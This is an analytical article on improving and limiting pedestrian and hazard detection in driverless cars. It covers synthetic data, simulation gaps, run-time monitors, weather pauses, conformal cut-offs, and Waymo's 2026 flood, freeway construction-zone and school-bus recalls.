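Some published results for generated video are impressive. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), adding generated clips to 1,000 real ones raised a detector's score by 55%, about as much as having 9.3 times as much real data. In *Drive&Gen* (2025), a planner trained on both real and generated video planned better paths than one trained on real video alone in rain, and also at night for predictions three and five seconds ahead.

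But comparisons like these can be unfair. According to *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), researchers usually train a detector on generated video and then on real video, which gives it twice as many passes over the data as the detector trained only on real video. When the real-only detector was trained for twice as long, the benefit of generated video became negligible. The paper's own method, which inserts three-dimensional objects into real clips, still helped after equal training, with fewer than 2% generated samples.

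Choosing what to generate seems to matter more than generating a lot. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), an agent built on a GPT-6 model receives a list of the object types a detector handles worst. It edits the first frame of a real scene to insert such an object or change the weather, and a video model generates the frames that follow. In the first round, adding about one generated frame for every six real ones worked better than a method that replayed the existing dataset and added nearly one for every real frame. Zheng and colleagues found much the same with real clips.

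### How far simulated people are from real ones

The synthetic-to-real gap is the performance a detector loses between simulation and the road. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes it to differences in object appearance, weather, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition. Researchers measure the gap by training one copy of a detector on simulated scenes and another on real scenes, then testing both on real scenes.

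Xie and colleagues did this for the German motorway construction zone. They built simulated construction zones in CARLA, with six basic layouts, more than 100 purpose-made objects such as signs and barriers, and the rules of six regions. The table gives daytime AP on the real road, averaged over all object types.

| Training data | Lidar | Camera | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
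| Real ordinary roads only | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Real construction zone only | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Both real sets | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Both real sets and simulation | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Detectors trained on simulation alone almost completely failed on real recordings, although the same designs scored 0.97, 0.56 and 0.93 inside the simulator. Adding simulated scenes to both real sets helped all three designs, by day and at night, and helped those with a camera most. The simulation has 458 different pedestrians, compared with 55 in the real recordings, so it could help most with detecting pedestrians, but the averages don't show whether it did.

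*UnrealEvent* (Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle, 2026) scores pedestrians separately, and its results are less encouraging. It simulated an event camera, which keeps working in the dark because its pixels record only changes in brightness. A detector trained on simulated frames from a set of 50,692 had an AP50 for pedestrians of 0.89 on simulated test frames and 0.06 on real ones, where it missed about 90% of people. Further training on 2,436 real images raised the score on real frames to 0.36.

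Schoovaerts and colleagues also trained a detector from scratch on the same small set of real images. Averaged over pedestrians and vehicles, it scored 0.50, while the detectors trained first on simulated images scored 0.48 and 0.50, so the simulated data gave no improvement. The researchers think detection of pedestrians recovered less than detection of vehicles largely because every simulated pedestrian was the same three-dimensional figure with its default appearance, whereas they had used six vehicle models.

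Testing on partly simulated data can also hide the gap between simulated and real data. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) compares seven training mixtures of real and simulated event-camera data. On a validation set that was 47% simulated, balanced mixtures did best and the mostly real mixture did much worse. On entirely real test data, the score rose with the share of real training data.

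Simulated scenes therefore seem worth adding when a team already has real recordings of the right kind of road and the simulation is varied. None of these experiments supports replacing real recordings with them.

### Models that are already trained

Pretraining addresses the shortage of labels by teaching a model from other data before it sees labelled road scenes. To train on unlabelled video, engineers hide part of a frame, or the next few frames, and adjust the model until it can fill in what is missing. The hidden part serves as the answer, so nobody has to draw boxes around pedestrians. To fill in a half-hidden pedestrian well, the model must represent how bodies look and move. Other models learn from captioned pictures, which connect words such as "pedestrian" to many different images. Engineers then train either kind of model further on a smaller set of labelled road scenes.

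Some pretrained models, called vision-language models, take pictures and text as input and produce text. Waymo uses them for scenes that need interpretation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It also uses large models to train smaller ones that can run on the car.

A driving model that needs fewer labels may still need many hours of recorded driving. KE:SAI, an open-source research group, reports in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) that NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of recordings, probably selected from more than a million hours. KE:SAI's own model is tiny by comparison and trains in under a day on one eight-processor machine, yet it scored higher in a simulator than Alpamayo 1 and its successor. This suggests a vast collection of recordings isn't always necessary, at least for a good simulated score.

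Models with only general pretraining have done poorly on construction zones. The best one that Ghosh and colleagues tested on ROADWork scored 4.2 out of 100. A detector that Xie and colleagues trained only on their simulated construction objects scored 5.7 on the same real images. Trained on real ROADWork labels instead, it scored 38.0, and trained on both, 43.2.

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), released in July 2026, tried to close this gap without more hand-drawn boxes. It started from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that recognises cones but doesn't reliably connect them to where the car should go. Existing models first list the objects in each ROADWork frame, with their rough positions and distances, and track them between frames. A large language model uses the list to choose the driver's decision from a fixed set, and to name the decision's causes without seeing what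 happened next. It then writes a one-sentence reason, such as moving left because cones close the right lane. GPT-5.2 grades the annotations, and the pipeline keeps only those that score at least 8 out of 10.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL to write the reason, name a manoeuvre and draw a path. Finally, they rewarded it when the path bent as the named manoeuvre required. The table shows the results after each step on 110 held-back clips. Path error is in pixels because ROADWork marks paths on the image.

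| Model | Path error | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no construction training | 16.1 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, no construction training | 18.1 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on recorded paths | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| With written reasons | 11.9 | 12.3% |
| With a named manoeuvre | 11.0 | 11.5% |
| With the reward for consistency | 10.7 | 7.0% |

Most of the improvement in path error came from 14,331 samples of ordinary recorded driving, before the new annotations were used. The later steps mattered more for avoiding obstacles. The annotations are cheap, and an experienced annotator who graded 100 of them agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 92. But Jiang and colleagues still had to make them specifically for construction zones, so although pretraining made labels cheaper here, it did not remove the need for them. The held-back clips also came from cities in the training set. GPT-5.2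 is about a year old, so newer general models may do better without further training.

### What a simulator leaves out

The most serious objection to simulated scenes is that a simulator can only show hazards that its makers thought of or that appear in its training data. UnrealEvent's single walking figure is an obvious example. The problem is subtler in Dash2Sim, where every scene comes from a drive that ended safely. The recordings therefore contain no near-misses or crashes, and somebody has to invent them.

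A simulator's model of the sensors can be incomplete too. IIHS found in track tests that two cars did not brake for a dummy when it wore reflective strips on its arms and legs, and it does not know why. A simulator built before those tests would probably have drawn the strips as bright patches on a visible person, and the simulated car would have stopped however many times the scene was run.

Choosing which scenes to simulate by the detector's weaknesses, as in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, still depends on labels, because the weaknesses are found by scoring the detector on labelled categories. If nobody labelled people in wheelchairs separately, the detector has no separate score for them. A video model trained on recordings that rarely show them may also generate them inaccurately, and the detector then learns from those inaccurate images.

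Waymo responds that Genie 3 learned from far more than Waymo's own driving, so it can generate things the fleet has never encountered. This is an advantage, and dashcam clips from other people's cars help in the same way. Simulators are also good at combining familiar things, such as a costume, fog and a broken street light, in scenes that no one has filmed. An engineer still has to request the scene, or a program has to generate it by chance, and the model has to reproduce how each part affects the sensors. If a part is missing, the simulated score does not drop, so the team has to discover the omission through a track test, a fleet recording or a crash.

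## The case for limiting where and when the car drives

More video, sensors and simulation help a detector find people in a wider range of scenes, but no dataset covers everything a car could meet. The most cautious engineers would therefore let the car carry passengers only where and when tests had shown that it detects people reliably. The car would also have to notice when it was leaving those conditions. A Waymo blog post on weather (2019) opens with a similar rule from the writer's father-in-law, who taught his children not to drive on ice.

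A company that keeps its cars off the road in thick fog can do without a detector that works in thick fog, as long as it can reliably tell when fog is coming. That is an easier problem, but Waymo's experience with floods in 2026 suggests it is still hard.

### Setting limits and enforcing them

The conditions a car is allowed to drive in (its "operational design domain") interact, so testing a pedestrian detector on rainy days and dry nights doesn't show how well it works on rainy nights. If a company distinguishes five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four kinds of road, it has 60 combinations. For each one, it needs either test results on pedestrians or a rule against driving in it.

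Engineers can limit where the cars drive by removing a road from the cars' map, so that the route planner can't choose it. Waymo restricted freeway driving this way after its cars entered closed freeway construction zones. A map limit works even when the sensors' view is poor, but only for hazards whose location somebody knows beforehand.

Limiting the weather a car drives in depends on forecasts and live measurements, and official data is often too coarse. For example, the weather station on Mount Umunhum, south of San Francisco, is at 3,553 feet, while most clouds in the area sit between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so it can't detect fog on the roads below (Waymo, 2022). Many other stations are at airports. Waymo has therefore built its own weather map.

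When a slow or stationary car can't resolve a situation, remote staff can look through its cameras and decide whether and how it should go on. They can't make up for the car failing to detect a pedestrian, because by the time they had looked at the picture and reacted, it would usually be too late to brake.

If the car can't go on, it has to stop by itself, preferably at the kerb and out of traffic. Engineers call this stopped state a "minimal risk condition". A driverless car has nobody to hand control back to, so how well it stops matters a great deal.

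### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that the car had detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and driven on. The water swept the car into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026).

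Waymo decided on a safety recall four days later and reported it in May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. As in Tempe, the sensors had picked up the danger but the software responded badly, so a better detector would not have helped.

As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply the change to every one that day without writing to owners or booking garage visits. Few other car safety defects get even a partial remedy so quickly.

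But these changes only made a car less likely to encounter a flood. The filing does not yet describe any change to what a car would do when it reached one. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

Nine days after that letter, a storm hit Atlanta. A Waymo car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a 20-minute commute took Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, two and a half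 hours. Her car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park, where an agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water and got stuck again, while cars in the other lane were getting through.

Waymo told the paper that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio, the fifth city, had been off since late April.

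### The San Francisco storms of November 2026

Six months later, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm and put fewer cars on the road beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports. At about 10:20 a.m., one of the remaining cars stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street, blocking one of the few lanes still usable. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes a passenger who had been in a car for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support. Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m.

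Before the next storm's rain began, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and public safety advisories, ABC News reported. City officials were already asking people to avoid nonessential travel. The mayor announced that the pause was indefinite, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

The Oak Street car was more cautious than the one in San Antonio because it stopped at the water. That protected the car but made the traffic worse. A safe stop therefore depends on where the car stops as well as when, and a street with one passable lane may have no good place to stop. Pausing service early avoids the problem if the forecast arrives in time.

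### Monitors that run while the car drives

Forecasts and maps are mainly useful before a trip starts. During the trip, software called a run-time monitor tests whether the perception system's readings are still reliable. Monitors check for blocked or weakened sensors, scenes unlike the training data, and conflicting readings from different sensors.

Degradation detection, the check for blocked or weakened sensors, can use the car's motion. As the car drives, everything in a camera picture shifts from frame to frame except what is stuck to the lens, so a patch that doesn't change for several seconds is probably dirt or ice. The software can also measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, because a wet or misted lens blurs fine detail. Clear sky has little detail too, so the software has to compare each part of the picture with what that camera normally records there. For lidar, it can count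 reflections from the road surface. In fog, reflections from distant parts of the road disappear, while false reflections from the air near the car multiply.

The car can also use its map to test its sensors' range. If the map shows a lamp post 60 metres ahead and neither the camera nor the lidar finds it, the range at that moment is probably below 60 metres. The car can then choose a speed at which it can stop within the range it has left. With the half-second delay and wet-road braking used in earlier calculations, a range of 30 metres allows about 29 mph. The safe speed is lower, since someone in a dark coat fades from view sooner than a lamp post. A car that relies on cameras alone depends heavily on checks like these, which is why a US investigation of Tesla concerns how its software handles poor visibility.

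A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, which the software can use to detect unfamiliar scenes. Engineers record the average μ and the typical spread σ of each number over the training pictures. For a new picture with numbers *z*, the software adds up (*z* − μ)²/σ² over the list, and a large total means that the picture is unlike those the detector trained on. If engineers set the alarm limit so that 99% of familiar pictures fall below it, the other 1% will still raise alarms, about one every ten seconds at ten frames a second. The software therefore has to wait until most of the recent frames are over the limit before it treats a scene as unfamiliar.

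This check can miss the cases that matter for pedestrians. A road worker in reflective strips takes up a small part of a picture that may otherwise look ordinary, so the total barely changes even if the detector can't find the worker. A strange advertising hoarding could raise an alarm on a street where the detector is finding everyone. Even a detector that can reject whole images needs well-chosen confidence cut-offs. Taylor and colleagues describe one, by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania from 2023, that missed 58% of objects in driving images from another collection when its cut-offs were tuned on familiar pictures, though only 13% of its reports were wrong.

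Disagreement between sensors is the most direct sign that the car is missing people, and software can use it to estimate the miss rate without labels. Suppose the lidar detects 60 people in an hour and the camera detects 54 of them. The camera's detection rate is then about 90%. If the next hour is rainy and the camera detects only 39 of 60, the rate has fallen to 65%, and the car should slow down or leave the road.

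The estimate tends to be too optimistic, because both sensors have trouble detecting people who are far away or half-hidden, and people whom both miss aren't counted. False lidar detections have the opposite effect. The estimate also takes time to become precise. With 60 people, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, and a single car may need an hour to pass that many. Pooling the counts from all the cars in a district would give an answer sooner, at least in a large fleet.

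A monitor is only useful if the software responds sensibly to it, for example by slowing down, keeping lower-confidence detections, calling remote staff or stopping. The San Antonio car had detected the water but had no rule for stopping in response.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee for each kind of weather

Keeping boxes with lower confidence means choosing a new cut-off, and Taylor and colleagues take theirs from a method that comes with a statistical guarantee, called conformal risk control. Engineers collect *n* labelled images from one kind of weather and run the detector on them without changing it. For a given cut-off, they work out the share of labelled objects missed in each image and average those shares to get *R*. They accept the cut-off only if

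(*n* · *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

Among the cut-offs that pass, they use the highest, because it produces the fewest false alarms.

The added 1 stands for the next image. If that image comes from the same mixture as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be the easiest, the hardest or any other of the *n* + 1 images. Nobody knows how many of its objects the detector will miss, so the formula counts all of them as missed. If the average share missed is still within the target, the expected share missed in the next image is at most the target. With few labelled images, this assumption accounts for most of the average that the target allows.

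| Labelled images | Highest *R* allowed for a 10% target | Highest *R* allowed for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |
| 9 | 0% | No guarantee possible |
| 19 | 5.3% | No guarantee possible |
| 99 | 9.1% | 0% |
| 199 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 999 | 9.9% | 0.9% |

With fewer than nine images, no result can meet a 10% miss-rate target, even if the detector finds every pedestrian. A few hundred images per condition are plenty for that target, so the method suits rare weather better than retraining does. Stricter targets need more images, and a 10% miss rate is uncomfortably high for pedestrians.

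The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because it covers only an average over images, with each image counting equally. If a detector finds everyone in 90 images and misses the only pedestrian in each of the other ten, *R* is 10%, although each of those ten misses could be fatal. The formula also treats each image separately, so it doesn't limit how long the detector can miss the same person.

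The promise depends on new images resembling the labelled ones. Fog lasts for minutes or hours, and one bank can be much thicker than those in the collection. Taylor and colleagues tested a single cut-off for all weathers on 200 random divisions of the data, and in 98% of them it exceeded its 20% target in fog. Separate cut-offs for each weather fix this only if the car can identify the weather, and the team's attempts to do so from the camera image alone did not reliably detect fog.

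Using a separate cut-off for each type of weather didn't consistently reduce the total penalty for misses and false alarms either. Taylor and colleagues found that the total was between 2% lower and 3% higher than with a single cut-off. Their alternative method estimates the probability that each box is real and doesn't need a weather label, but its estimates were too low in fog, where 17% of the boxes it rated at around 9% were real. They plan to correct the probabilities for each condition, which would require weather labels again.

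The method may be most useful when it shows that no cut-off meets the target. Taylor and colleagues' detector missed more than a tenth of objects at every cut-off, so none could meet a 10% target. A company that got that result for night-time fog would have measurements to justify excluding it from the car's operating conditions until it had a better detector.

### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback of a pause is that people can't use the service. Waymo has paused in San Francisco because of a forecast, because of flooding already under way, and, in December 2025, because of a flash-flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports. A pause doesn't always make the streets safer, because some people who would have taken a robotaxi will drive themselves. In a 2019 post, Waymo cited a federal estimate that weather contributes to 21% of US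 crashes. If the cars detect pedestrians in the rain better than tired human drivers do, pausing service could do harm. The request to avoid nonessential travel probably reduced that risk in the November storms, though the mayor also told people to finish their errands and holiday travel on the first day of the pause, as ABC News reported.

Limits also slow down learning. Cars that never carry passengers in fog don't record pedestrians in fog, so a company has to collect that video with test drivers or do without it.

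A storm or a power cut can strand many cars at once because it affects every car already on the road. If 500 cars each need a minute of remote help once an hour, about eight people can handle the work. If each car needs that help ten times in 90 minutes, as often as the San Francisco passenger's car pulled over, the work takes about 56 people, more than a company staffed for an ordinary day will have. Something similar seems to have happened in December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Press reports described a backlog of requests to remote staff and cars stopped in intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

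Forecasts will miss some floods and predict others that never come, so the company has to choose which error it prefers. Taylor and colleagues' rule for doubtful boxes applies here too. If sending cars into a flood is as bad as 19 needless pauses, the company should pause whenever the chance of flooding reaches 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At a 5% chance, 19 in 20 pauses will be unnecessary, which riders and investors will notice. Waiting for an official alert means fewer needless pauses, but in Atlanta the flooding began before the alert.

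Some floods, such as those from a burst water main, come without a forecast. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to one.

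## Whether fixing known failures prevents new ones

Each time its cars have driven somewhere they shouldn't, Waymo has changed their software or operating limits and sent them back out. How much safer this makes the fleet depends on whether a fix also works in places the engineers never studied. If it does, fixing one failure can improve how thousands of cars handle a class of situations. If each new site needs its own fix, there will always be sites the cars can't yet handle, because road crews keep setting up new closures.

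People who put data first mostly expect fixing known failures to prevent new ones, while people who want tight operating limits mostly doubt it. Waymo's 2026 record in freeway construction zones is probably the best public evidence, but it doesn't clearly support either side.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, one car in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

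Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Every driverless vehicle had the software by 29 June. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, perhaps because the cars first drove without passengers.

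In the autumn, Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again. Waymo's next filing lists at least eight entries between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

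On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a department spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, who called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another on Interstate 280 that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. An officer swerved in front of that car to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

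| Dates in 2026 | Cars | How they got in | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Between cones in the Bay Area | Recall of 3,871 vehicles, new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Into closed freeway lanes | Software update |
| After 6 November | 3 | Into lanes closed with cones | Freeway pause in every city, another recall |

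The department dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November, which would put them before Waymo's update. But according to Waymo's filing, three cars entered closed lanes after the update. Either one of the dates is wrong or there were two groups of three. This matters for judging the November update but not the June one, because all eleven autumn entries happened at least three months after the last car received the June software. However, the eleven entries involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, and the June recall covered only the fifth.

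The recall Waymo filed on 19 November covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November, the company still had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). In the meantime, its cars are staying off freeways except for tests with a trained specialist on board.

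Waymo replied to the DMV that the Highway 101 entries "did not involve any injuries or collisions". Nor did the 13 spring entries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. That counts in Waymo's favour, but 24 entries are too few to show that such entries are safe. If each one had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of 24 in a row without one. The DMV's objection, however, was that the cars kept entering places where people were working. At 65 mph a car needs about 75 metres to stop on a dry road, by the same calculation that gave 15 metres at 25 mph.

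### What the counts can and can't show

The thirteen spring entries are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they fell on only three dates. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others that pass it will probably misread it too. Counting closures is therefore a better way to judge whether repairs carry over than counting cars, and there may have been only a handful of problem closures in the spring.

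The more important missing number is how many closures the cars handled correctly. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in roughly six weeks from the start of October. These counts alone can't show whether the June software helped, because Waymo had a larger fleet by the autumn, had added Austin to its freeway cities, and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the software halved the failure rate per closure while the cars passed twice as many closures, the counts would be about the same. The autumn filing, as Wilkins summarises it, also lists nothing between the June repair and 1 October.

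The June repair did not stop cars from entering closed lanes, and nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it made such entries rarer. The DMV's position doesn't depend on whether it did. Groveman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions following 18 May, and a regulator can reasonably ask for more than a lower rate of entries when workers are standing in the road.

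### Two faults in one recall

In the June filing, Waymo attributed the defect to software that was failing to recognise construction zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Only the first is a perception fault. In the second case, the car may have detected the closure and entered it anyway because the software treated something else, such as a vehicle braking in its own lane, as the greater danger. More labelled video of cones would not fix that. The flood recall was similar, since the car had detected the water and driven on.

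Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to recognition failures alone. It gives both causes for the seven Bay Area cars but doesn't say how many cars had each fault, so it is hard to know how much of the problem better training data could have solved.

A self-driving car can fail to recognise a freeway closure because it misses the cones or because it doesn't treat them as a barrier. Cones on a freeway often stand 15 metres or more apart, which leaves gaps wide enough to drive through. Even when the detector finds every cone, another part of the software must join them into a line that the car must not cross. Boxes drawn around cones teach the detector to find them, but not what a row of them means.

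The June remedy addressed both causes. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked the zones higher against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down seems the part most likely to prevent new failures, because the car only has to detect that something may be wrong, not read the layout correctly. Waymo also changed its operations to flag pre-planned zones, but this doesn't help with a closure that a crew sets up after a crash.

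Another part of the remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Press accounts of the Interstate 280 incident don't mention any construction there. If there was none, the June repair would not have applied, even though the car needed to respond better to an emergency vehicle. Limiting a repair this way makes it safer to release, because it can't change how the car drives in other situations, but it also means the repair can't help in them.

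In the first version of the filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July describes the remedy in more detail. Neither version describes how Waymo tested the remedy, so the public record doesn't show whether the engineers tried it on closures they had not used to develop it. The first cars were back on freeways nine days after Waymo began installing the software.

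None of the entries, as Waymo and the DMV describe them, involved a car failing to detect a road worker, so they are evidence about how cars read road layouts. They still matter for pedestrian detection because a team that repairs a pedestrian detector also needs the change to work elsewhere. People probably differ less from city to city than barricades do, which should help. But two cars didn't respond at all to IIHS's dummy in reflective strips, so some failures to detect people may be just as specific to particular conditions.

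### School buses and police signals

Waymo had a similar experience with school buses. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (10 December 2025), Waymo reported that its cars would stop for such a bus and then set off again too early. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received new software.

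On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

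The December repair was meant to stop the software from moving the car off too soon. In January the car detected the bus and sent remote staff the right question, but it moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer. The software may therefore have been working as its designers intended. Fixing one route to the failure had left another open, through the remote staff whom Waymo also relies on as a safeguard. The June remedy for construction zones gave remote staff more scope to help a car that has entered one, which is useful only if their answers are right.

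Human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Three passed while the Waymo was waiting, another passed before the agent replied, and the car behind the Waymo followed it through. No one was hurt. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* notes that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing Austin's school buses after several attempts to correct the problem. The NTSB mentions another reported case two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

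According to Rivers, the other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand. The school-bus recall of December 2025 was also for cars that stopped and then moved off too early. The two faults may be unrelated in the software. But an engineer who had treated the school-bus problem as one example of a general fault, where a car obeys a temporary order to stop but moves off too soon, would have had a reason to test police signals eleven months earlier. Hale notes that Waymo had already patched the police-signal defect when it filed the recall.

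### An experiment that held one pattern back

Field records can't separate a repair's effect from everything else that changed. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for construction zones in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*. They gave six driving models built on vision-language models images from ROADWork and asked each to draw a path. A path counted as a failure if it averaged more than 50 pixels from the human driver's path and ended more than 100 pixels from its endpoint. By that standard, in most cases the models failed in 70% to 82% of the scenes.

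The researchers sorted the failures into eight patterns. Some are road layouts, such as a lane shift or a turn inside the zone, and others are typical mistakes, such as overreacting to signs. They then built a library of repairs. For each failed case, a vision-language model is given the image with the bad path drawn on it and picks the relevant rules from a list, such as returning to the original lane after the zone. It then writes a short program that marks the drivable road and chooses a destination. The system checks that the destination is on the road and close to where the human driver went. If it isn't, the model tries again. The program is added to the library once it passes or the allowed attempts run out. In a new scene, the car runs the program from the most similar stored case. If no case is similar enough, the model plans the path itself.

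This is close to what a company does when it patches known failures. Liao and colleagues then stored repairs for only some of the patterns and tested on the eighth, turning inside a construction zone. The table gives the distance, in pixels on the image, between the end of the planned path and the end of the human's path.

| Repairs in the library | Error on the eighth pattern |
|---|---|
| None, GPT-4o alone | 354 |
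| None, Qwen2.5 alone | 487 |
| One other pattern | 703 |
| Seven other patterns | 275 |
| All eight patterns | 127 |

The error fell from 703 to 275 as the library grew from one pattern to seven. Liao and colleagues conclude that variety makes repairs carry over to new cases, and the steady fall supports them. But the fall is large partly because the initial error was so high. With repairs for a single pattern, the system did worse than either model without any repairs, presumably because it applied a program written for cones on a pavement to a turn.

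A fairer measure is how much of the available improvement carried over. Call the error without repairs *E*₀, the error with repairs for every pattern but this one *E*₁, and the error with repairs for this pattern too *E*₂. The share carried over is

(*E*₀ − *E*₁) / (*E*₀ − *E*₂)

For Qwen2.5 this is (487 − 275) / (487 − 127), or 59%, and for GPT-4o it is 35%. The study is inconsistent about which of the two models produced the repaired results, so the best estimate is between these figures. Either way, repairs for the seven other patterns considerably reduced the error on the eighth, and a repair for the eighth still cut the remaining error by more than half.

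That estimate comes from only one held-out pattern, though the researchers could have repeated the test with each of the others. The held-out pattern, the eighth, wasn't entirely new to the system either, since they had studied it while designing the method. The models are also more than a year old, and the task was to draw a path on a still image, which didn't involve detecting people.

The second test used 100 images from 15 real construction zones outside the areas in ROADWork. The repaired system's error on these images was 106, close to its average of 102 on ROADWork, and none of its paths hit anything. This suggests that repairs carry over well to new places with familiar layouts. The new zones may have been easier, though, because the unrepaired models did better on them. GPT-4o's error was 225, against 269 on ROADWork, and SimLingo's was 272, against 492.

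Liao and colleagues also tried retraining, the more usual repair, but when they trained Qwen2.5 further on ROADWork, its average error rose from 286 to 384. The error fell on two of the eight patterns and rose on the other six. Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained the newer Qwen3-VL on recorded paths from the same dataset, so the problem may be how Liao and colleagues did the training.

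Earlier evidence is also mixed. ROADWork's detectors performed best only with labels from each new city, while Zheng and colleagues' driving model, trained on enough clips, handled two kinds of scene that they had removed from its training data. Whether fixing known failures prevents new ones probably depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones.

### A test that would settle it

Suppose a company has logged 100 failures at construction zones and sorted them into kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. An estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next failure is of a new kind at about 12 in 100, the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of failures. So even if the company repaired every known kind perfectly, failures would continue at about 12% of the original rate. This estimate depends on how broadly the company defines a kind. If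 "entered a closed lane" is one kind, the log soon looks complete, but if every site is its own kind, every failure is new. The right definition depends on how far repairs carry over from one situation to another, which the company would need an experiment to measure.

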